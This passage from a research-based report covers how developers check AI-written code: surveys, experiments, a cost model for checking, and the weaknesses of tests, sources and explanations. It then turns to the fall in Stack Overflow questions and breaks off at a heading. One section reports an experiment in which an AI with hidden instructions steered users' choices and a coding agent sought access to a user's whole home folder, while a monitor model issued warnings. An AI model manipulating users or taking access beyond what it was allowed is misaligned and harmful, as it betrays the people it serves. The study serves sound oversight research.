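It is unclear whether taking more time helps programmers spot wrong answers. Kaufman and Murali's participants took an average of 123 seconds when they spotted a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. The extra time may not have led them to the error, because the think-aloud sessions suggest that people who already suspect an error spend longer confirming it. Extra effort can discourage people from correcting mistakes. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI had suggested, and they corrected fewer of its mistakes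 when a correction took more work.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it was labeled, by as much as 60% for a complex one of 25 lines. Shorter jumps between the points where their eyes rested would have indicated closer reading, but the jumps were no shorter for labeled code. Many participants believed they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly. The study did not measure whether they found the faults in it.

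Programmers' judgments of code can also change when they are told who wrote it. In Iannone, Camporese and colleagues' *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 125 students and professionals chose the better of two repairs for each of four security flaws. The researchers then told them that a person had written one of the repairs and an AI the other, although AI had written both. Most ignored this, but some switched to the repair labelled as human.

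### From experiments to ordinary work

Kaufman and Murali measured their rates on single functions with one assertion each. They expect larger programs to be harder to judge, but did not test any. The assertions came from models that are now obsolete. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but it's unclear whether the remaining mistakes are easier or harder to spot. Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and reviewers who see an error only once in ten or a hundred items may become less watchful.

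Participants received a $12 gift card however well they did, so they had little incentive to be thorough. Palod and colleagues paid for accuracy and still found that people accepted about half the wrong answers, so paying for accuracy is unlikely to be enough on its own. Kaufman and Murali do not mention whether participants could run the code. Programmers at work can, and running `common` on a list with repeats would have exposed its wrong assertion. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, respondents ranked running the code higher among their activities when an AI had written it.

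If programmers miss errors in AI-written code, they should eventually have to fix more bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined later bug fixes at a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-labeled change than within a week of other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were busier overall. Tests may have caught many of the errors that reviewers missed. The study could match changes with later fixes only by developer, project and date, and it could not count undiscovered errors.

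## When developers check AI answers and which checks work

Programmers can catch errors by running code, reading it closely or looking things up, but they do not check every answer, and each kind of check misses some errors.

### What the Stack Overflow surveys measured

In Stack Overflow's annual survey of programmers, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people chose one of six answers to a question about how much they trust AI output at work.

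| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI in 2026, compared with 31% in 2025, but the two figures come from different questions. The 2026 figure is the total for the four answers that begin with "I trust it". In 2025, the company asked whether people trusted the accuracy of AI output. Someone who uses AI only for low-risk scripts could have answered "no" in 2025 but would count towards the 87% in 2026.

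The source of the 31% is also unclear. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts trust in AI's accuracy at 29% that year, down from 40%. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives 31% as the share of developers who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024, rising to 46% in 2025. Trust may well have risen since then, but probably not threefold. The share of respondents who viewed AI tools favorably hardly changed, from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026.

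According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of programmers ask an AI when they need an answer, while 83% search online. Many respondents (64%) visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, but 16% visit it more to check the sources of AI answers. In 2025, about 35% said that some of their visits resulted from problems with AI. That figure is hard to compare with the 16% because someone can make such visits without visiting more often overall.

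Stack Overflow recruits volunteers for its survey largely through its own site, blog posts and emails (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Programmers who now ask an AI instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, and they may trust AI more than those who still visit. Fewer than half of the 30,903 respondents in 2026 answered the question about trust.

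### What developers say they check

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) asked 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, how they check AI-written code. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Another 45% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. The most common check was running the code and looking at the output (73%), while 27% used unit tests, small programs that each test one part of the code.

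All but one of the respondents (99%) had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This could happen even if such bugs were rare. If each piece of code a developer accepts has a 1% chance of a hidden bug, the chance of at least one in 500 pieces is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Four-fifths of the respondents used AI several times a day, so many would reach 500 pieces within months.

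People who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53). Careful reading may prevent bugs, but conscientious people may also take other precautions. About half of people with eight or more years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with 10% to 13% of those with up to seven years. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience made programmers better at judging assertions, so reading more may not help people find more errors.

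Latif and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and Facebook groups, so the percentages may not hold for programmers elsewhere. They also watched 14 developers build a small web application. One had doubts about some code but accepted it because he did not want to waste the tokens he had paid for, and he planned to fix any bugs later.

Researchers who write code for their own work report even fewer formal checks. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analyzed 506 written accounts of a single task done with AI. They collected the accounts in July and August 2025, nearly all from the United States.

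| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Looking at its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Asking the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Unit tests or a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% |
| Comparing with another AI | 0.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues counted a check only if the account mentioned it explicitly, and they counted "I tested it" as running the code, so the share who used tests is probably higher than they reported. Latif and colleagues' respondents ticked checks on a list and described their work in general, which may explain why ten times as many of them reported unit tests. Still, 29% of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents said they regularly used unit tests at work, and few seem to have used them for the AI code they described.

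The researchers' confidence in their ability to judge the code was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

### How well developers judge their own work with AI

Surveys depend on people knowing how AI affects their work, and a trial by the research organization METR gives reason to doubt that they do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

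Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that tasks would take nearly 40% less time.

The developers had recorded how long each task took. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the developers had to guess how long each one would have taken the other way. The researchers, however, could compare average times with and without AI across all the tasks. In a later post, METR (2025) called people's poor estimates a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

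METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the newcomers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty. The trial therefore probably underestimates how much time AI now saves.

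People's own estimates are still much higher. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold speedup, which would mean tasks took 67% less time. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey may overrepresent enthusiasts.

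These studies concern speed, but people have similar difficulty with errors. Latif and colleagues' respondents could report only the bugs they had eventually found. A developer who never discovers a bug can't count it and may conclude that a quick skim was enough.

### When a check is worth the time

Developers have limited time, so it makes sense for them to skip some checks. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

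*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds half of all errors, and each missed error wastes 60 minutes. If half the answers are wrong, a check saves 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 = 15 minutes on average, which is more than the five it takes. If only 5% are wrong, it saves 1.5 minutes and is not worth doing.

With the less accurate model, 50 of every 100 answers are wrong. The developer checks all 100, finds 25 errors and misses 25. With the better model, only 5 of every 100 answers are wrong, but the developer doesn't check any answers, so all 5 errors get through. The developer is still much better off, because 5 errors get through instead of 25.

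A small improvement in the model can increase the number of errors that get through. In this example, checking is no longer worthwhile when *p* falls below 5/(0.5 × 60), or about 16.7%. If 17% of answers are wrong, the developer checks everything and 8.5 errors per 100 answers remain, but if 16% are wrong, the developer checks nothing and all 16 remain.

Real developers can choose which answers to check, and the survey responses suggest that they do. Half of Stack Overflow's respondents trust AI when *c* is low because they can easily verify its output. Others trust it only for low-risk tasks, where *L* is low and skipping the check does little harm. People also rely on AI more when checking takes more effort, according to earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues cite.

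In the model, every error wastes the same amount of time, although a few errors can do far more damage than the rest. Suppose one error in a hundred wastes 20,000 minutes, or about eight working weeks, perhaps by leaking customer data. The average loss per error rises from 60 minutes to 259. Checking then saves 6.5 minutes on average even when only 5% of answers are wrong, so it is worthwhile. But a developer would see such an error only about once in 2,000 answers. Most developers would see only small losses for a long time and wrongly conclude that checking wasn't worthwhile.

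Losses also often fall on other people. A developer who saves five minutes by skipping a check may pass an error on to a reviewer or customer. *L* is then small for the developer, even if the total loss is large.

The model also leaves out false alarms. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers rejected 26% of the correct assertions. If checks reject correct answers at that rate and each rejection wastes ten minutes, the average check takes 1.3 minutes longer when half the answers are right, and 2.5 minutes longer when 95% are. False alarms therefore make checking less worthwhile as AI answers become more accurate.

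### What each check can miss

Checks differ in what they compare the answer with, and so in the errors they can find.

| Check | What it compares the answer with | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | The results someone expects for a few inputs | Faults that only other inputs trigger |
| Tests written by an AI | What a model takes the task to be | Misunderstandings that affect both the code and the tests |
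| Opening a cited source | The text of the page | Differences between versions, and claims the page does not cover |
| Reading an explanation | What the reader already knows | Errors in steps the reader cannot judge |
| Asking a second model | Another model's judgment | Faults that take specialist knowledge to recognize |

### Running the code

Running code quickly exposes crashes and obviously wrong results. In Latif and colleagues' study, the errors it missed were in programs that seemed to work. One respondent described a fix that silently disabled input validation, the part of a program that rejects unacceptable data. Such a program behaves normally until someone enters unacceptable data. Other errors included outdated packages and a server and web page that no longer used the same format for the data they exchanged. Two of the 14 observed developers relied almost entirely on what appeared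 on the screen and did not read the code. Neither could find the relevant code when the researchers asked them to explain or change it.

Running the code also helps less when nobody knows what the result should be. O'Brien and colleagues note that scientists often write programs to explore data or simulate things they cannot observe directly. A chart may look reasonable even if the program has dropped a tenth of the measurements. Comparing the output with a known result is a stronger check, but only 7.5% of the accounts mentioned it.

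A project's existing tests can also pass when an AI's change is wrong. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared AI-written changes to open-source projects with the changes people had made, both by running the projects' tests and by tracing the code by hand. In some of the incorrect changes, the model had altered nothing. If no test covers the bug, an unchanged program gives the same test results as a successful fix.

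### Tests written by AI

A test consists of an input and an expected result, and a good input is no use if the expected result is wrong. Suppose an AI uses a set to remove duplicates from a list, on the mistaken assumption that sets keep their order. It might test the program with the list 3, 1, 3, 2, which exposes the fault, but base the expected result on its own code and write 1, 2, 3 instead of 3, 1, 2. The faulty program would then pass.

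*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that AI-written tests miss faults in large part because of the results they expect. Even when the researchers supplied inputs that triggered the faults and a description of what the program should do, the tests detected at most about 30% of the faults.

Tests written by a model are less effective when the faulty code is already in the conversation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected wrong solutions to Python problems from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They then asked the models for tests, either in the same conversation after the faulty code, as often happens in ordinary use, or in a new conversation containing only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct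 one.

Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. The difference was statistically significant for all five models. Asking models to reason step by step or review their own tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

Writing more tests did not help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and then reviewed its tests, and 4,374 when it worked from the descriptions. The smaller set found more faults, although both sets ran about 97% of the lines of code. A developer who sees thousands of passing tests and nearly complete coverage could easily overestimate how well the code has been checked.

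Both detection rates would probably be higher for ordinary bugs, because the researchers left out the faults easiest to detect and kept the hardest one for each problem. The models were also smaller than the best ones available. But the comparison between the two ways of writing tests is fair, since both used the same faults.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same effect with real bugs. They tested 11 models, most of them from 2025, on 318 faulty methods (named blocks of code) from Java projects. One method was supposed to compare two pieces of text, but wrongly treated "abc" as different from "abc" when Java stored them as different types of object. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring them to be different, so the test would fail once someone fixed the method.

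As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose having a model first describe what the method is meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. This produced fewer tests that confirmed a bug and more that found one. Giving the model the description along with the code was not enough. For correct code, the two-step approach caused about as many false alarms as the usual one.

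*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI for code, so the AI usually writes both together. The paper argues that such tests are no longer independent evidence that the code is correct.

AI-written tests can still be worthwhile because they take little time. If asking for tests and running them takes one minute and a missed error wastes 60 minutes, tests that catch 14% of errors save time on average when more than 12% of answers are wrong. If they catch 25%, that threshold falls to under 7%. Passing the tests doesn't prove an answer is correct, so it isn't a reason to skip other checks.

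### Cited sources

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources, and 52% called it very important. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, only 8.9% of researchers mentioned consulting a source of any kind. These figures don't show how many errors people find by opening a source.

A link makes an answer easier to check by saving the reader a search. A reader who doesn't open the link has verified nothing, but may still find the answer more persuasive because of it. Developers don't always trust links. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), one participant searched Google instead of opening a link from ChatGPT, although the link was correct.

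Opening the source works best for narrow claims, such as the name of a setting or whether sets keep their order. It works less well when the page describes a different version of the software. Three-quarters of Latif and colleagues' respondents had received outdated answers that sounded confident, and an old documentation page may support such an answer. Documentation also rarely covers a particular company's program, so developers can use it to confirm what a function does without learning whether it is the right one to use.

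### Explanations

Asking an AI to explain its answer is easy, but the explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In Palod and colleagues' experiment from May 2026, one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In Kaufman and Murali's study, explanatory comments raised programmers' confidence without improving accuracy overall.

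Explanations helped more with the law school questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, from April 2026, which compared them with three alternatives.

| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Its answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Its answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
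| Its answer and its own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations did better than the experts' on both measures.

Readers could check the law school explanations against the question itself, whereas Palod and colleagues' science problems required knowledge that many participants lacked. Programming questions can be like either. Readers can check an explanation that points to a specific line of the program in front of them, but when an explanation depends on how an unfamiliar library works, they have to look that up or trust the explanation.

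Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. For example, some systems require users to attempt the problem before seeing the AI's answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that such measures make people rely on AI less without making them better at choosing when to rely on it. In signal detection terms, the measures raise the cutoff for accepting an answer but do not improve discrimination between right and wrong answers.

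### A second model

A second AI can watch for problems during a conversation or review the finished work. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested the first approach with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had secret instructions to steer the person towards a particular choice. In one of those two, the AI was a coding agent that tried to get access to all the files in the user's home folder.

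In half of the experimental conditions, the researchers added a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send the user private warnings but could not block anything. Without the warden, 65.4% of decisions matched the choice the AI was pushing for, compared with 30.4% with it. These figures include people who would have made that choice anyway. The warden was older and weaker than the model it monitored, so even a less capable model can help.

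When the AI had no hidden goal, however, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. The experiment tested protection against deliberate steering, and an honest mistake about a programming library may have fewer signs for a warden to detect.

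AI code review works much better on some kinds of bugs than others. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions. In every run, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stopped one step early or a wrong rule for leap years. For bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known rates. In all five reviews, the AI questioned whether the data was in order, missed the wrong method and said the function was correct. The experiment was tiny, but it suggests that an AI reviewer needs a description of what the code should do, and that adding a second model helps less when both make the same errors.

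In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained models to criticize AI-written code. According to the summary in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these critics caught more bugs than people working without help. For naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

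A developer can often check a critic's warning by running the code. If a critic warns that `list(set(items))` may change the order of the items, the developer can confirm this in seconds by running the code on the list 3, 1, 3, 2. Running the code won't settle a vaguer warning, such as that a design may be hard to maintain.

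## What has happened to public question-and-answer sites

Programmers who doubt an AI's answer can also ask other people, and for years Stack Overflow was the main public place to do so. The site received about 207,000 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 969 in September 2026.

### How many questions people still ask

These figures come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a tool anyone can use to search the database behind Stack Overflow and its sister sites. The query counts the questions from each month. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the results as of late October.

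| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| July 2026 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

By October 24, people had posted another 808 questions, which put October on course for about 1,000.

The count of new Stack Overflow questions for a given month depends on when someone runs the query. In early August, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reported 1,442 for July. A week later, Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) reported 1,304, and by late October the count was 1,175. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* got 1,346 from a separate public interface to the site's data.

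The Data Explorer's count for a given month shrinks over time, partly because it omits deleted questions, and moderators and askers keep deleting old ones. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an early count of 25,566 questions for December 2024, and the current count is 30% lower. Recent months have had less time for deletions, so the true fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the current counts show. The difference is small, though. If half the questions from March 2014 had since been deleted, the fall to 1,304 would be 99.7% instead of 99.4%.

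Deletions cannot explain all the changes, because some counts have gone up. The count for June 2026 rose from 1,076 in August to 1,705 in October. Someone may have restored deleted questions, or the database may have changed in another way. Small month-to-month changes therefore mean very little. In August, the data showed a 34% rise from June to July, but by October they showed a 31% fall.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

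The number of questions had already fallen by nearly half between March 2014 and the release of ChatGPT. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* attributes this to stricter moderation from 2014 onward, when the site began to close duplicate and low-quality questions faster. Newcomers could see a question closed within minutes, with a link to an eight-year-old thread that might not address their problem. Huxiu cites a 2022 study of 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. In 2018, one of the company's vice presidents wrote that too many people found the site hostile or elitist.

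The site's success may also have reduced the need to ask new questions. It already holds about 24 million, and a programmer who finds the answer by searching has no reason to post.

These explanations fit a slow decline better than a sudden one. According to yearly totals in PPC Land, the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, then by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. If the decline had continued at 15% a year after November 2022, the site would have received about 58,000 questions in September 2026.

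Researchers use a more careful version of this projection, called an interrupted time series. They fit an equation such as

*Y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *P* + *d* × *s*

where *Y* is the number of questions in a week, *t* the number of weeks since the data begin, *P* is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and *s* is the number of weeks since the event (0 before it). The earlier trend is *b*, *c* is any sudden jump, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. The method separates a new decline from an old one, but *c* and *d* also absorb anything else that changed at about the same time.

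### Comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites

A comparison group can remove some of these other influences. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then weak at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. TechRadar's *Could AI finally bring an end to Reddit's SEO dominance?* reports that similar sites with restricted access to ChatGPT did not show the same drop.

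This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose weekly posts on Stack Overflow fall from 100,000 to 69,000, while those on the comparison sites fall from 10,000 to 9,200. Stack Overflow keeps 69% of its posts and the others keep 92%. Dividing 0.69 by 0.92 gives 0.75, so Stack Overflow has lost 25% relative to the others. (These numbers are invented.)

The result measures ChatGPT's effect only if all the sites would have changed at the same rate without it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed only Stack Overflow. For example, the site's ban on AI-written answers in December 2022 may have removed some posts. Its unwelcoming culture is a less likely explanation, because it had existed for years and would have had to get much worse that winter.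 The 2023 moderators' strike began in June, just after the six months ended, so it came too late to affect the estimate. The estimate could also be too low, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions on ChatGPT.

Differences between programming languages on Stack Overflow also suggest that AI contributed to the decline. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports that posts about Python and JavaScript, which are both common in language models' training data, fell significantly more than the site's average. But strict moderation could produce a similar pattern, because questions about popular languages are more likely to be duplicates.

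The decline also cannot always be divided between AI and the site's culture. A programmer who disliked having questions closed may have stayed until a chatbot offered an alternative. Both causes were then necessary for the departure, so it cannot be split into a percentage for each. Pang and colleagues say that AI accelerated the decline but was not its only cause.

### Which questions disappeared

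In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied about 2.27 million questions on 30 programming languages, posted between November 2020 and November 2025. Their most detailed analysis covers 662,894 questions about Python.

To measure difficulty, four people sorted 324 questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. The researchers used the 124 questions on which all four agreed to check an AI model's labels. The model then sorted 54,600 Python questions, 30 for each day of the study.

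| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% |

(The columns do not add up to exactly 100%, probably because the paper mixes averages with figures for particular weeks.)

Advanced questions make up a larger share of a much smaller total. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions on Stack Overflow fell by 86%, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, and basic questions fell by 99%, from about 36,600 to about 280.

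The exact shares are uncertain because the human judges agreed unanimously on only 38% of the questions. The researchers checked the AI model on those clear cases, so it may do worse on the rest. Han and colleagues also measured the complexity of the code in people's questions by counting decision points such as branches and loops. Across 13 programming languages, complexity rose to about 4.9% above its earlier trend. This supports the claim that questions have become harder, although the change is far smaller than the change in shares.

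The subjects of the questions changed too. Han and colleagues used software to sort the Python questions into 50 topics, then compared the ten most common before ChatGPT with the ten rarest. Common topics, such as loops and extracting data from web pages, fell as a share of questions, while rarer ones, such as testing tools and particular databases, rose. They found no such shift when they ran the same analysis on 2019 to 2022, so it is less likely that the change was a gradual one that began before ChatGPT. All 30 programming languages lost questions, and those with the most earlier questions tended to lose them fastest, though earlier volume accounted for only 23% of the variation between languages.

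Han and colleagues conclude that the loss of easy questions was almost entirely in well-documented subjects, but their figures support this less strongly than their wording suggests. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly change in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points under the most common tags (subject labels that askers attach) and by 0.11 points under the rarest. Only the first change was statistically significant. But the rarest tags make up about 0.2% of all tags used, so the estimate for them is bound to be imprecise, and the true difference between the two groups could be small.

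The tag for OpenAI's programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the company's models, was rare but grew quickly. Its share rose from 0.008% to 0.150%, almost 19 times its earlier level. Advanced questions about the interface often involved tools that had appeared only after ChatGPT, such as agents built with LangChain, a toolkit for writing programs that use language models. Older models had been trained on little or no text about such tools, so people building software with AI had reason to ask other people for help. The tag still made up only a tiny part of the site, which was shrinking overall.

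Earlier studies found a similar shift towards unfamiliar problems. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes work by Sharma and Li, who found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of all posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Many of these questions combined specialized subjects in new ways and had nothing to do with AI. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) also concluded that people were increasingly bringing their harder problems to the site.

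### Who left and who stayed

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. It classified 926,739 people by what they had posted in the first year. Those with at least ten posts counted as consumers if at least 80% of their posts were questions, and as producers if at least 80% were answers. Consumers made up only 1.2% of users and producers 2.2%, because about 95% of users had posted fewer than ten times.

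When ChatGPT came out, the average number of answers per consumer rose by 0.175, from about 1.1 a year earlier. The average per producer fell by about 0.22, from about 3.8. Consumers also asked slightly fewer questions. The share of consumers' answers that askers accepted fell by 2.0 percentage points, while producers' share rose by 2.3 points. Consumers' answers also became slightly more similar to ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, which suggests that some people were using it despite the ban.

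Much of what Kim and colleagues describe as a shift from asking to answering reflects who stopped posting. The number of consumers who wrote at least one answer fell from 7,308 in the year before ChatGPT to 3,413 in the year after. Those who answered in both years wrote about as much as before, averaging 2.77 answers and then 2.75, while those who stopped had averaged only 1.83. Their departure raised the group's average, even though its total fell from roughly 16,000 answers to 9,100.

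A July 2026 working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland follows 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to Huxiu's summary, low-reputation users had always left faster, but high-reputation users began leaving at an increasing rate in 2022 and gradually caught up. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that the most skilled contributors were leaving disproportionately, which is easy to misread as meaning that experts were more likely to leave than novices. For example, if the share of experts leaving each month rises from 2% to 4% while the share of novices stays at 5%, the rate for experts has doubled, but a novice is still more likely to leave.

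Ching attributes the departures to what he calls signal compression. Good answers used to show that their writers had spent years learning a subject. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* explains that experts may feel others no longer recognize or value their work, now that anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with AI. But activity records show when people stopped contributing, not why. Experts may also have left because there were fewer questions to answer, and ChatGPT cannot have caused departures before its release on November 30, 2022.

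Du and colleagues studied seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, and found that newcomers were the ones leaving. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports that the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half in the communities where AI answers best. The number of committed regulars barely changed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, by contrast, found that posting fell among users of all experience levels.

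These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. An expert who goes from twenty answers a month to two may still count as active despite contributing 90% less. Reputation also reflects past work, so a user with a high reputation may have been losing interest for years, whereas a committed regular is by definition still taking part. The studies also cover different communities, and only some are limited to Stack Overflow. Kim and colleagues' data end in November 2023, when Stack Overflow still received tens of thousands of questions a month, so they cannot show who asks and answers the thousand or so now posted each month.

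### Why Reddit did not show the same decline

People kept asking for help on Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion communities. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities where people seek practical information, such as legal, medical or technical advice, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants. A chatbot can answer many of the questions in the first group but cannot easily replace the photos, projects and conversation in the second.

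Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to those in the hobby communities between the period from December 2021 to May 2022 and the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's release. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of 14%, so there may have been no change, but a fall as large as Stack Overflow's 25% is very unlikely.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the comparison for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had an effect. For informational communities, the results averaged about zero. The test mattered more for six communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as one for simple explanations. Posts there had been falling relative to the hobby communities for at least five years before ChatGPT's release, at almost exactly the same rate as after it, so the 18.3% fall after the release is not strong evidence that people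 were asking AI instead.

If a site was already losing 15% of its questions a year and the comparison sites were more stable, the comparison could show a false effect of several percent over six months. Some of the 25% estimated for Stack Overflow may therefore be an older decline. The later losses are much harder to explain this way, because a decline of 15% a year would not have reduced 109,000 questions a month to fewer than 1,000 in less than four years.

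Ibrahim and Zaki tested whether AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human posts on Reddit by scoring 274,411 posts with software that estimates how machine-like a text is. They estimated that between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts grew by two to three percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities. A difference of about 5.1 points would have been needed to hide a fall of 8.3%, the smallest that earlier research had reported for Reddit. The upper end of some of their estimates exceeds 5.1 points, so they cannot completely rule out a hidden fall of that size.

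Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison covers only the first six months, when far fewer people used AI. By 2024–25, posts in informational communities had risen by 24% relative to hobby communities. They do not attribute this rise to AI, because Google had made a licensing deal with Reddit and begun showing AI summaries in its search results, and both may have changed how many people visited Reddit.

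The subject of the questions probably explains part of the difference between the two sites. A programmer can often run a chatbot's code within seconds to see whether it works, but someone asking about a lease or a symptom can't test the answer that way. Subject doesn't explain all of the difference, though, because Burtch and colleagues (2024) found that questions on Stack Overflow fell by more than 10% after ChatGPT's release, while Reddit's developer communities showed no decline. They suggest that people also visit Reddit for recognition and shared experience. Stack Overflow was designed to collect answers, and its rules discourage conversation, so it had less to offer once people could get answers elsewhere.

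### Stack Overflow's reply

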